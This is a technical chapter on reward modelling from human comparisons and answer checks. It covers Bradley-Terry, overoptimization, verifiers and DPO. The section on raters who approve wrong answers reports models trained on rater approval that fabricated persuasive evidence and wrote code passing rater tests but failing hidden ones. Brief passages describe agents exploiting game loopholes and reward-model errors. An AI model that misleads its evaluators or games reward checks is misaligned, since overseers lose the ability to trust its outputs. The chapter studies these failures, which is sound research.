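People supply choices, but the policy needs scores. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a positive strength, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another is its share of their combined strength. If we write the strength of response A as $e^{r_A}$, then

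$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. If $r_A$ is 1.1 higher than $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-1.1})$, or about 75%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

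To fit the reward model, developers make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr).$$

If the model scores the preferred response 1.1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29. If it scores the rejected response 1.1 higher, the loss is −log 0.25, or 1.39, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

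Now suppose that many raters compare the two ticket chains, and 60% choose "the changes cancel" because it sounds right. Let $g$ be the score of the cancelling chain minus the score of the correct one. The average loss is

$$L(g) = -0.6 \log \sigma(g) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-g),$$

and its slope is $\sigma(g) - 0.6$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(g) = 0.6$, which gives $g = \log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. The reward model has fitted the data perfectly, and it scores the wrong chain 0.41 higher. Hiring more raters from the same population only makes the 0.41 more precise.

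Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This reduces the influence of careless clicks on the reward model. If the model scores one clip 5 points higher and a rater picks the other, the loss is 2.9 instead of 5.0. But the allowance doesn't correct for a misconception that raters share, because those errors aren't random. With it, the 60% vote for the cancelling chain implies a gap of 0.45, slightly larger than before.

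Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard, that would mean about 84% of contractors preferred the same response in a typical pair. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on at about the same rate, 72.4%. High agreement shows that raters apply a similar standard, but they would also agree perfectly if they all made the same mistake, such as believing that the changes cancel.

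### Why a score has no zero

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. If we add 100 to the scores of both ticket chains, every predicted choice stays the same, so the comparisons can't determine whether the correct chain should score 2 or 102. The added amount could also differ from one question to the next. Ouyang and colleagues choose to shift the scores so that those of the contractors' own responses average zero.

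This doesn't affect the choice among answers to one question, because their scores all shift together, but it matters if someone wants to discard every answer below a certain score. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the near miss that ends in 40 to the shuffled chain that ends in 1.25. The near miss then scores 1.1 higher, the same gap as between a clear correct chain and a clumsy correct one if 75% of raters prefer the clear one. The reward model can't learn from the comparisons that both chains are wrong in the first case and right in the second.

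### Doing better than the best demonstration

Rankings have a major advantage over plain demonstrations because they can help a learner do better than the best example it was shown. Suppose a robot's three recorded runs cover 2, 5 and 9 metres. A learner that imitates the best run will cover about 9 metres. A learner that also knows how the runs rank can infer that the score rises with distance, then practise until it covers 20 metres.

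Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) based their T-REX method on this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 playthroughs by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score and fitted a reward model to pairs of short excerpts with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward alone.

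*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) presents D-REX, which doesn't need a person to rank the recordings. It trains an imitator on unranked demonstrations, then produces worse examples by making the imitator choose a share of its moves at random, from 2% to 100% in the Atari games. D-REX assumes that more random moves mean worse play and ranks the examples accordingly. The table compares each method's average game score with the score of the best demonstration it received.

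| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

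T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of the seven games here and on two simulated robots. These are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. The Q\*bert scores are enormous because D-REX used a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points.

The failures on Hero and Pong show the risk of extrapolation. In the robot example, a score that rises up to 9 metres and then falls fits the ranking as well as a score based on distance. The score the learner finds depends on the network and the data. In Pong, T-REX's reward model learned to score long games higher than winning ones.

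Real people made many mistakes when they ranked the recordings. The majority vote of six online workers matched the true order in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, yet T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. In a separate test on one robot, it tolerated having about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Correct comparisons can outweigh errors that fall in different directions, but not a mistake that most raters share.

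D-REX gets its labels in much the same way as a program that shuffles the numbers in a correct chain. Both label an example according to how it was damaged, so the label is right only if the damage made the example worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum checked this in their nine tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that noise may not have this effect in more complex domains. Shuffling doesn't always make a chain worse either, because some shuffled chains are still correct.

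No answer to the ticket question can be better than the correct one, 37.5, so going beyond the demonstrations in reasoning would mean solving problems for which the data contain no correct chain. The reward model would have to recognize a correct chain on problems harder than those the raters judged, and the Atari results provide little evidence about whether it can.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

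On hard problems, raters may not be able to recognize a correct answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model is trained on their approval in such cases. They used two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and programming problems with hidden tests, and trained one 7-billion-parameter model for each task.

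For the reading questions, they used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to these questions, and the other on general comparisons of chatbot responses. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. This imitates their raters, who tried about two simple cases per program. The reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements.

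The researchers then had 35 readers and 10 programmers judge answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the training. Readers had three minutes and programmers had ten. The table shows, in percent, how often they misjudged an answer overall and how often they approved a wrong one.

| Task and reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
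|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of this task | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general comparisons | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, raters became less accurate than chance. They did make an effort, using the full three minutes for reading and spending slightly longer on the programs. The model trained on the reading task invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. One program from the trained programming model passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests but usually failed the rater's first test.

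A control in which the researchers rewarded only correct answers provides the most useful comparison of the two kinds of label. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose much less. The reading model's explanations became unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure, which is a better reaction to a wrong answer than confident approval.

The set-up may partly explain the reading result. The paper's list of training data gives the model's input as the question and the options, without the passage. The paper also describes the model as selecting quotations from the passage, so the list may be incomplete. If the model never saw the passage, it could do little to become more accurate, and making up quotations was the obvious way to win approval. The programming model had all the information it needed, but its reward came from a program instead of people's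 choices, and the increase in raters' errors was only just statistically significant.

### Too much optimization

A reward model can also make a policy worse even when the raters make no mistakes. It is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so it will score some responses incorrectly. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward responses with high scores, including those whose scores are too high. Researchers call the resulting loss of true quality over-optimization.

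The ticket example shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model writes the correct chain 49% of the time, a bare wrong answer 49% of the time and the cancelling argument 2% of the time. Their scores are 1, 0 and 1.41, keeping the earlier gap of 0.41 between the cancelling argument and the correct chain. Multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score, and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the best policy under the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

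| Penalty | Correct chain | Bare wrong answer | "The changes cancel" | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.52 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 70.0% | 25.7% | 4.3% | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 81.4% | 1.5% | 17.1% | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 28.9% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 1.29 | 2.39 |

At first, the reward model helps a lot, because it correctly ranks the two common responses. Once the policy gives almost no bare wrong answers, it can raise the score further only by writing the cancelling argument. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the worst of three responses begins at 2% and has the highest score.

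Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Asking people to rate every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons without random errors, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

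The true score rose and then fell, in a regular way. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{or}\quad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The left formula applies when a program picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, and the right formula applies to reinforcement learning. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty. In the left formula, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The researchers worked out the left formula with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

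Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more. The KL penalty didn't raise the policy's true score at a given distance from its starting point. It worked like stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

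These experiments leave out human error, so they show how much damage a reward model's own mistakes can do. With real raters, the policy can exploit both kinds of mistake. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Fresh comparisons during training prevented this because people saw the new behaviour and could rate it lower.

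Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues' law doesn't specify.

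### Scoring correctness instead of preference

If the question has a known answer, developers can train a model, called a verifier, to predict correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a chain's final answer is right, and developers train it on sampled chains that a program has graded. A step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model, estimates the probability that each step is right.

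Lightman and colleagues score a whole chain by multiplying its step probabilities. For the flawed ticket chain, a step-level model might give "40 × 1.25 = 50" a probability of 0.98 and "50 − 10 = 40" a probability of 0.10, for a score of 0.098. The correct chain might get 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these numbers have a fixed meaning, so a program can reject both chains if both score low. However, the product penalizes long chains, since ten steps at 0.95 each give only 0.60.

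"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its verifiers by having a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and counting how often the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. The verifier trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. The paper also tested the verifiers on recent exams, which the model couldn't have seen in training, with 100 solutions per problem. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "vote" means choosing the most common answer.

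| Exam | Problems | Vote | Outcome labels | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| Maths competitions | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The verifier trained on step labels does best on every exam. The one trained on outcome labels does worse than a simple vote on three of the four exams, and beats it overall only because of the competition problems.

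The two verifiers also trained on different solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. For step labels, the researchers mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current verifier rated highly, which meant it must have misjudged at least one step. The outcome verifier trained on more than ten times as many solutions, picked at random. In a cleaner experiment, the large step-level model replaced the human labellers and labelled the same solutions in different ways for smaller models. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. In another small-scale test, choosing convincing wrong solutions made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

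The labelling procedure also protected against shared misconceptions, because labellers saw the correct final answer, though not a worked solution. A labeller who believes that equal percentages cancel would see that the answer is 37.5 and know to look for a mistake in a chain that ends in 40. Someone comparing two chains without the answer would not know to look for one.

In an earlier study of grade-school maths by Uesato and colleagues (2022), step labels and final-answer labels led to similar error rates. Lightman and colleagues think their own results differed because that study used far fewer step labels. They used their verifiers only to select solutions, so their exam results don't show what happens when a policy trains against the verifiers' scores.

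### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Human step labels are still scarce, and most newer work replaces them with automatic ones. *MM-PRM* (2025) divides the sources of step labels into human annotation, repeated completion from a given step, and tree search, which organizes these completions more efficiently. For one comparison in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), a model finishes the solution eight times from each step. If two of the eight completions from "50 − 10 = 40" correct the error and reach 37.5, the step gets a score of 0.25.

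Language models can also judge each step directly. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), university graduates checked such judgements, and a judgement counted as correct only if both the verdict and the reason for it were correct. GPT-4o was right on 66.8% of steps and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 72.6%. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that automatically generated step labels can still be worse than judgements by people or language models, and that keeping only the labels several methods agree on improves reliability.

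Step-level models also struggle with problems harder than those they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that they usually failed to generalize beyond grade-school and standard competition maths. Ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step did better.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly against step scores may exploit quirks of the step-level model without reasoning any better. Preference scores can be exploited in the same way. The early reasoning models therefore relied on simple rules that checked the final answer and the format, according to *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026). Such rules are much harder to exploit when a program can check the answer.

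Recent methods are designed to use step scores with less risk. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, the verifier finds the lowest-scoring step of a finished chain, and the model rewrites the solution from there. In the flawed ticket chain, the model would keep "40 × 1.25 = 50" and redo the rest. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge that labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The judge is rewarded only for the final prediction, so the training data needs no step labels. The judge still gets better at checking steps, because finding the wrong step helps it predict the outcome.

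### Preference and correctness side by side

Human preference learning, like learning from correct and flawed chains, uses pairs of responses to the same question and can train a reward model with the same loss, but the label means something different in each method.

| | Human comparisons | Correct and flawed chains |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | People's choices, or a model that imitates them | An answer key, a program, or someone who checks the steps |
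| What is compared | Two responses, both of which may be right or wrong | A right chain and a wrong one, each of which could get its label without the other |
| What the signal can express | How much better one response is in any respect that raters notice, but not whether either is right | Whether a chain is right and, with step labels, where it goes wrong, but not which of two correct chains is better |
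| How it fails | Shared misconceptions and persuasive writing raise the scores of wrong answers | Faulty keys, unreadable answers and lucky results put chains on the wrong side |

Suppose two chains both reach 37.5, and one also explains that the fall applies to a bigger number than the rise. That explanation is very useful to a student who wants to understand percentages. Raters can reward it, while a program that checks the answer gives both chains a 1.

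A reward model trained only on correct and incorrect solutions can also give high scores to persuasive but flawed reasoning. Di and colleagues' plausible flawed chains scored about as well as correct ones under such a model. A program that compares the answer with 37.5 would have rejected them. Checking each new answer therefore gives more protection than using a network trained to predict the result of the check.

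For questions with checkable answers, developers can check the answer first, then compare the chains that pass by the quality of their reasoning. The 2026 survey describes a method for code, Posterior GRPO, that adds a reward for good reasoning only when the final program is correct. Under this rule, the cancelling argument gets no reward for sounding right. A chain that reaches 37.5 through two errors that cancel would still pass, and could get the extra reward if its reasoning looked good. For essays, advice and other responses with no answer to check, developers have to rely on comparisons or on a model that imitates them.

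## Training a model directly on pairs of chains

Learning from human comparisons usually takes two networks and a long stage of generating responses with the policy and scoring them. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train the policy directly on pairs, with a loss very close to the one for fitting a reward model. They tested DPO on summaries, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text. Developers have since applied it to reasoning chains, where it sometimes makes the correct chain less probable.

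### From the penalty to a loss

The derivation starts from the objective in the previous section, where the policy $\pi$ earns a reward $r$ but pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Papers on DPO call $\pi_0$ the reference model. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the rule that gave the percentages for the ticket question under different penalties. $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. For a language model it is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute, so the formula doesn't seem to be of much practical use. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward instead:

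$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same question. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. This holds in the ticket example, where, with $\beta = 1$, the correct chain went from 49% to 70.0% and the cancelling argument from 2% to 4.3%. The logarithms of the new-to-old ratios are 0.36 and 0.77, and their difference, 0.41, equals the gap between the two scores. The policy therefore contains the reward differences, so no separate reward model is needed.

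Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a correct chain $y^+$ and a flawed chain $y^-$:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The number $m$ is the margin. To compute it, a developer needs only the probabilities of the two chains under the policy and the reference model, so the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. For pairs from another source, they first fine-tune the model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference.

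When 60% of human raters chose the cancelling argument, the loss was lowest at a gap of 0.41. For pairs of correct and flawed chains, the answer key always ranks 37.5 above 40, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The penalty was supposed to limit how far the policy moves, but with these labels it doesn't give the loss a minimum, so the developer has to decide when to stop training.

### What an update does to each chain

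The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\bigr].$$

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the correct chain's probability up and the second pushes the flawed chain's down, with the same coefficient. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and rises to 0.88 at a margin of −2, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

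Consider the ticket pair with matched formats:

> 40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 × 0.75 = 37.5. The ticket costs 37.5.
>
> 40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 − 10 = 40. The ticket costs 40.

The chains are identical up to the second 50, so DPO's upward push on the correct chain and downward push on the flawed one cancel exactly. At the next token, training correctly favours the multiplication sign over the minus sign. After that, DPO pushes down the probability of every token in the flawed chain, including the harmless words "The ticket costs". It pushes the same words up in the correct chain, but the contexts are so similar that each push also affects the other chain.

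### How the correct chain can lose probability

The loss depends only on the margin, and the margin can grow while both chains become less probable. This table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and gives changes in log-probability since the start of training.

| Correct chain | Flawed chain | Margin | Loss | Probability of the correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | Unchanged |
| +1 | −19 | 2 | 0.13 | 2.7 times higher |
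| −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.13 | 148 times lower |

The last two rows have the same loss, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell them apart. A fall of 5 makes each of the 15 words and symbols in the correct ticket chain about 28% less probable on average, which makes the whole chain about 150 times less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other responses. If it goes to the same solution in different words, this does no harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that this is less likely in maths, because few of the possible responses are correct, and cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance on maths and reasoning.

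Razin and colleagues produced displacement with just one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, on average over ten prompts. Variants such as "yes" became more likely, so the drop was mostly harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

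A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model represents the context and each possible next token as lists of numbers, and a token scores highly if its list matches the context's. Suppose each list has only one number, which measures disagreement, and "Yes" is at −3, "No" at 3 and "Never" at 4. Lowering the context's number by 1 multiplies the probability of "No" by $e^{-3}$, "Never" by $e^{-4}$ and "Yes" by $e^{3}$, before rescaling. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 85%, 10% and 5%, they end at 4%, 0.2% and 96%. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 23 times as probable as "Never", up from 8.5 times, but the model will usually output "Yes". Real models use thousands of such numbers and training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, so the effect may be less extreme.

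For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 chat pairs, with scores differing between groups. Preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, and they gained probability when the scores were lowest. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement in these data.

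The score also depends on length, because the dot products between these vectors are nearly always positive. If they all equalled $c$, the wordy near miss, which has 21 words and symbols to the correct chain's 15, would score 15 × 21$c$ − 15²$c$ = 90$c$. The rewritten near miss, which also has 15, would score zero. Matching lengths may therefore reduce displacement as well as remove length as a cue.

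Displacement can undo earlier training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests more often by training it with DPO on pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training requests instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Keeping the correct chain probable

One remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct chain, as Pang and colleagues (2024) do in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. With a weight $\lambda$ and $|y^+|$ tokens in the correct chain, the loss becomes

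$$L = -\log \sigma(m) - \lambda\, \frac{\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}.$$

If $\lambda = 1$ and we count each word or symbol as a token, the DPO part improves by 0.57 in the last row of the table, while the new term gets worse by 5/15, or 0.33. The total still improves, so displacement is still possible. But the loss is now clearly lower in the middle row than in the last, which steers training toward the middle row, and more strongly when $\lambda$ is larger.

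In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a term like this largely kept the preferred response's probability from falling. It may also explain why Singh and colleagues got much better results with CPO, which includes the fine-tuning loss, than with DPO on the same pairs. But the term doesn't always help. In one comparison in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), it roughly halved both alignment scores relative to plain DPO, from 9.37 to 4.25 and from 16.77 to 8.45.

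DPO-Positive, by Pal and colleagues (2024), puts the protection inside the margin. It subtracts

$$\beta \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}\right),$$

which is zero unless the correct chain has become less probable than it was at the start. With $\lambda = 5$, the last row of the table loses 2.5 from its margin, which drops to −0.5, and its loss rises to 0.97. That is worse than no training, while the middle row is unaffected. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the method is aimed particularly at pairs that differ in few tokens.

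A developer can also leave out the risky pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding the fine-tuning loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell. Such a filter discards most of the pairs, which is wasteful if each one took work to make, and a similarity filter applied to reasoning chains might discard the near misses first.

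### Pairs that divide at one step

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) pairs single steps instead of whole chains. It adds the correct steps before the first mistake to the question, then compares the wrong step with a correct one. In the ticket example, the model receives the question and "40 × 1.25 = 50", and learns to prefer "Then 50 × 0.75 = 37.5" to "Then 50 − 10 = 40".

With 10,000 such pairs and fewer than 500 training steps, Lai and colleagues raised accuracy on the MATH competition problems by almost 3 points for models with over 70 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, reached 70.8%. They also found that reasoning steps the model had generated itself worked better than those from people or GPT-4. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) uses the same arrangement to train small models to diagnose faults.

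Step-DPO helps because the two chains in each pair split at the mistake, so training pushes down only the step that contains it. Ordinary DPO also pushes down the correct steps in the flawed chain, because two independently sampled chains usually differ from the first words. Removing the shared opening from the loss changes nothing by itself, since the upward and downward pushes on it cancel anyway. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) criticizes Step-DPO for ignoring all the other steps, and gives every step its own reward instead. Neither method guarantees that the correct step becomes more likely, because two continuations of the same text may have very similar representations inside the model.

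### Eight times the data

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn more from correct and flawed chains together than from correct chains alone. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write and solve new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, then trained 7-billion-parameter models in three ways on growing numbers of these problems. The last column of the table shows roughly how many problems each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

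| Training | Chains | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Correct ones from the stronger models | 8 |
| Fine-tuning | The model's own, if the final answer is right | 4 |
| Step-level DPO | Correct ones, plus the model's own wrong ones cut at a bad step | 1 |

The paper claims this as an eightfold gain, but the improvement in accuracy is less dramatic. In the paper's fitted curves for ordinary fine-tuning, the error rate falls with the number of problems $D$ as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Eight times as many problems would therefore cut errors by 27% on GSM8K but only 10% on MATH, for example from 60% of problems wrong to 54%.

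To find the bad step, they sampled eight wrong solutions per question. After each step, they had the model finish the solution and estimated the chance that at least one of five completions would be right. They cut the solution after the first step where this chance was lowest. For example, if the chance is 80% after "40 × 1.25 = 50" and falls to its lowest, 10%, after "50 − 10 = 40", the flawed chain in the pair ends at 40. The method needs fewer problems from stronger models but more computing power, since with six steps in each solution, even five completions per step means 240 completions per question.

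The change in the chance of success is the step's advantage, here −0.7. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for suitably chosen pairs with the same opening, DPO has the same best policy as a form of weighted imitation, which maximizes the average of

$$\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\; e^{A_i/\beta},$$

where $y_i$ is a step and $A_i$ its advantage. With $\beta = 0.5$, a step that leaves the chance unchanged gets a weight of 1, and the bad ticket step gets 0.25. The experiments only approximate this, because they compare a complete correct solution with a shortened wrong one, and the two needn't have the same opening.

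The paper's explanation for the gain is that correct solutions often contain spurious steps. In one example, a girl needs $100 for a wallet and has half the money. The solution calculates 100 × 2 = 200, never uses the 200, and still gets the right answer. A program that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model to write such steps, which might lead to wrong answers on other problems.

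To test the explanation, the researchers inserted steps that usually led to failure into solutions that still ended correctly. Fine-tuning on these solutions made the model worse. Step-level DPO then improved its accuracy by more than 6%. The explanation also fits the finding that adding more of the model's own correct solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping and, on GSM8K, lowered accuracy.

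Training on whole flawed chains didn't have the same effect. Ordinary DPO with the model's own wrong solutions was no better than fine-tuning, even after the researchers tuned $\beta$. Choosing the wrong solution with the largest edit distance from the correct one helped somewhat, but less than finding the bad step. In *GPO* (2025), which builds on the same theory, DPO focused on critical steps beat plain DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points.

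How well step-level DPO works also depends on the starting model. On an artificial path-finding task, Setlur and colleagues found no benefit when they started from a model that had been fine-tuned for too long on correct answers. Such a model has memorized the training problems, so its completions succeed even from poor steps and can no longer be used to identify which steps are bad.

### Learning from the difference between weak responses

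Finding bad steps takes an answer key and many completions. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* avoids both by labeling a larger model's response as better without checking it. It also tests what the rejected response contributes, using chat responses from models weaker than the ones being trained. Its scores are averages over eight tests.

| Model | Before | Imitating the better response | DPO on both |
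|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation pulls the model toward the weaker responses, whereas DPO moves it in the direction from the worse response to the better one. The paper proves a version of this for a simple classifier with two imperfect teachers. If one teacher is more accurate, the difference between them points toward the truth on average, and in high dimensions their errors rarely reinforce the student's. The model would still learn nothing about percentages from two weak chains that both cancel them, but it could learn from some other difference between the chains.

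A deliberately silly experiment shows that DPO can push a model far beyond the examples in its training pairs. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs gave 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1. The model learned to write more headings, but the pairs set no upper limit.

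Training on the difference between a better and a worse response doesn't always help. DPO made an 8-billion-parameter model worse when the preferred responses came from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and the rejected ones from Qwen models with 32 or 14 billion. Training lowered the probability of both responses. Since both were much better than the model's own, the paper suggests that training made good behaviour less likely.

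*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training on pairs of long reasoning chains. After a first round of fine-tuning, further imitation of chains from Qwen3 32B lowered performance. The developers instead paired chains from that model with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and used DPO on 200,000 prompts. They didn't filter the rejected chains, reasoning that errors there may add to the contrast. They found that stopping early was important, and that later reinforcement learning gained more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

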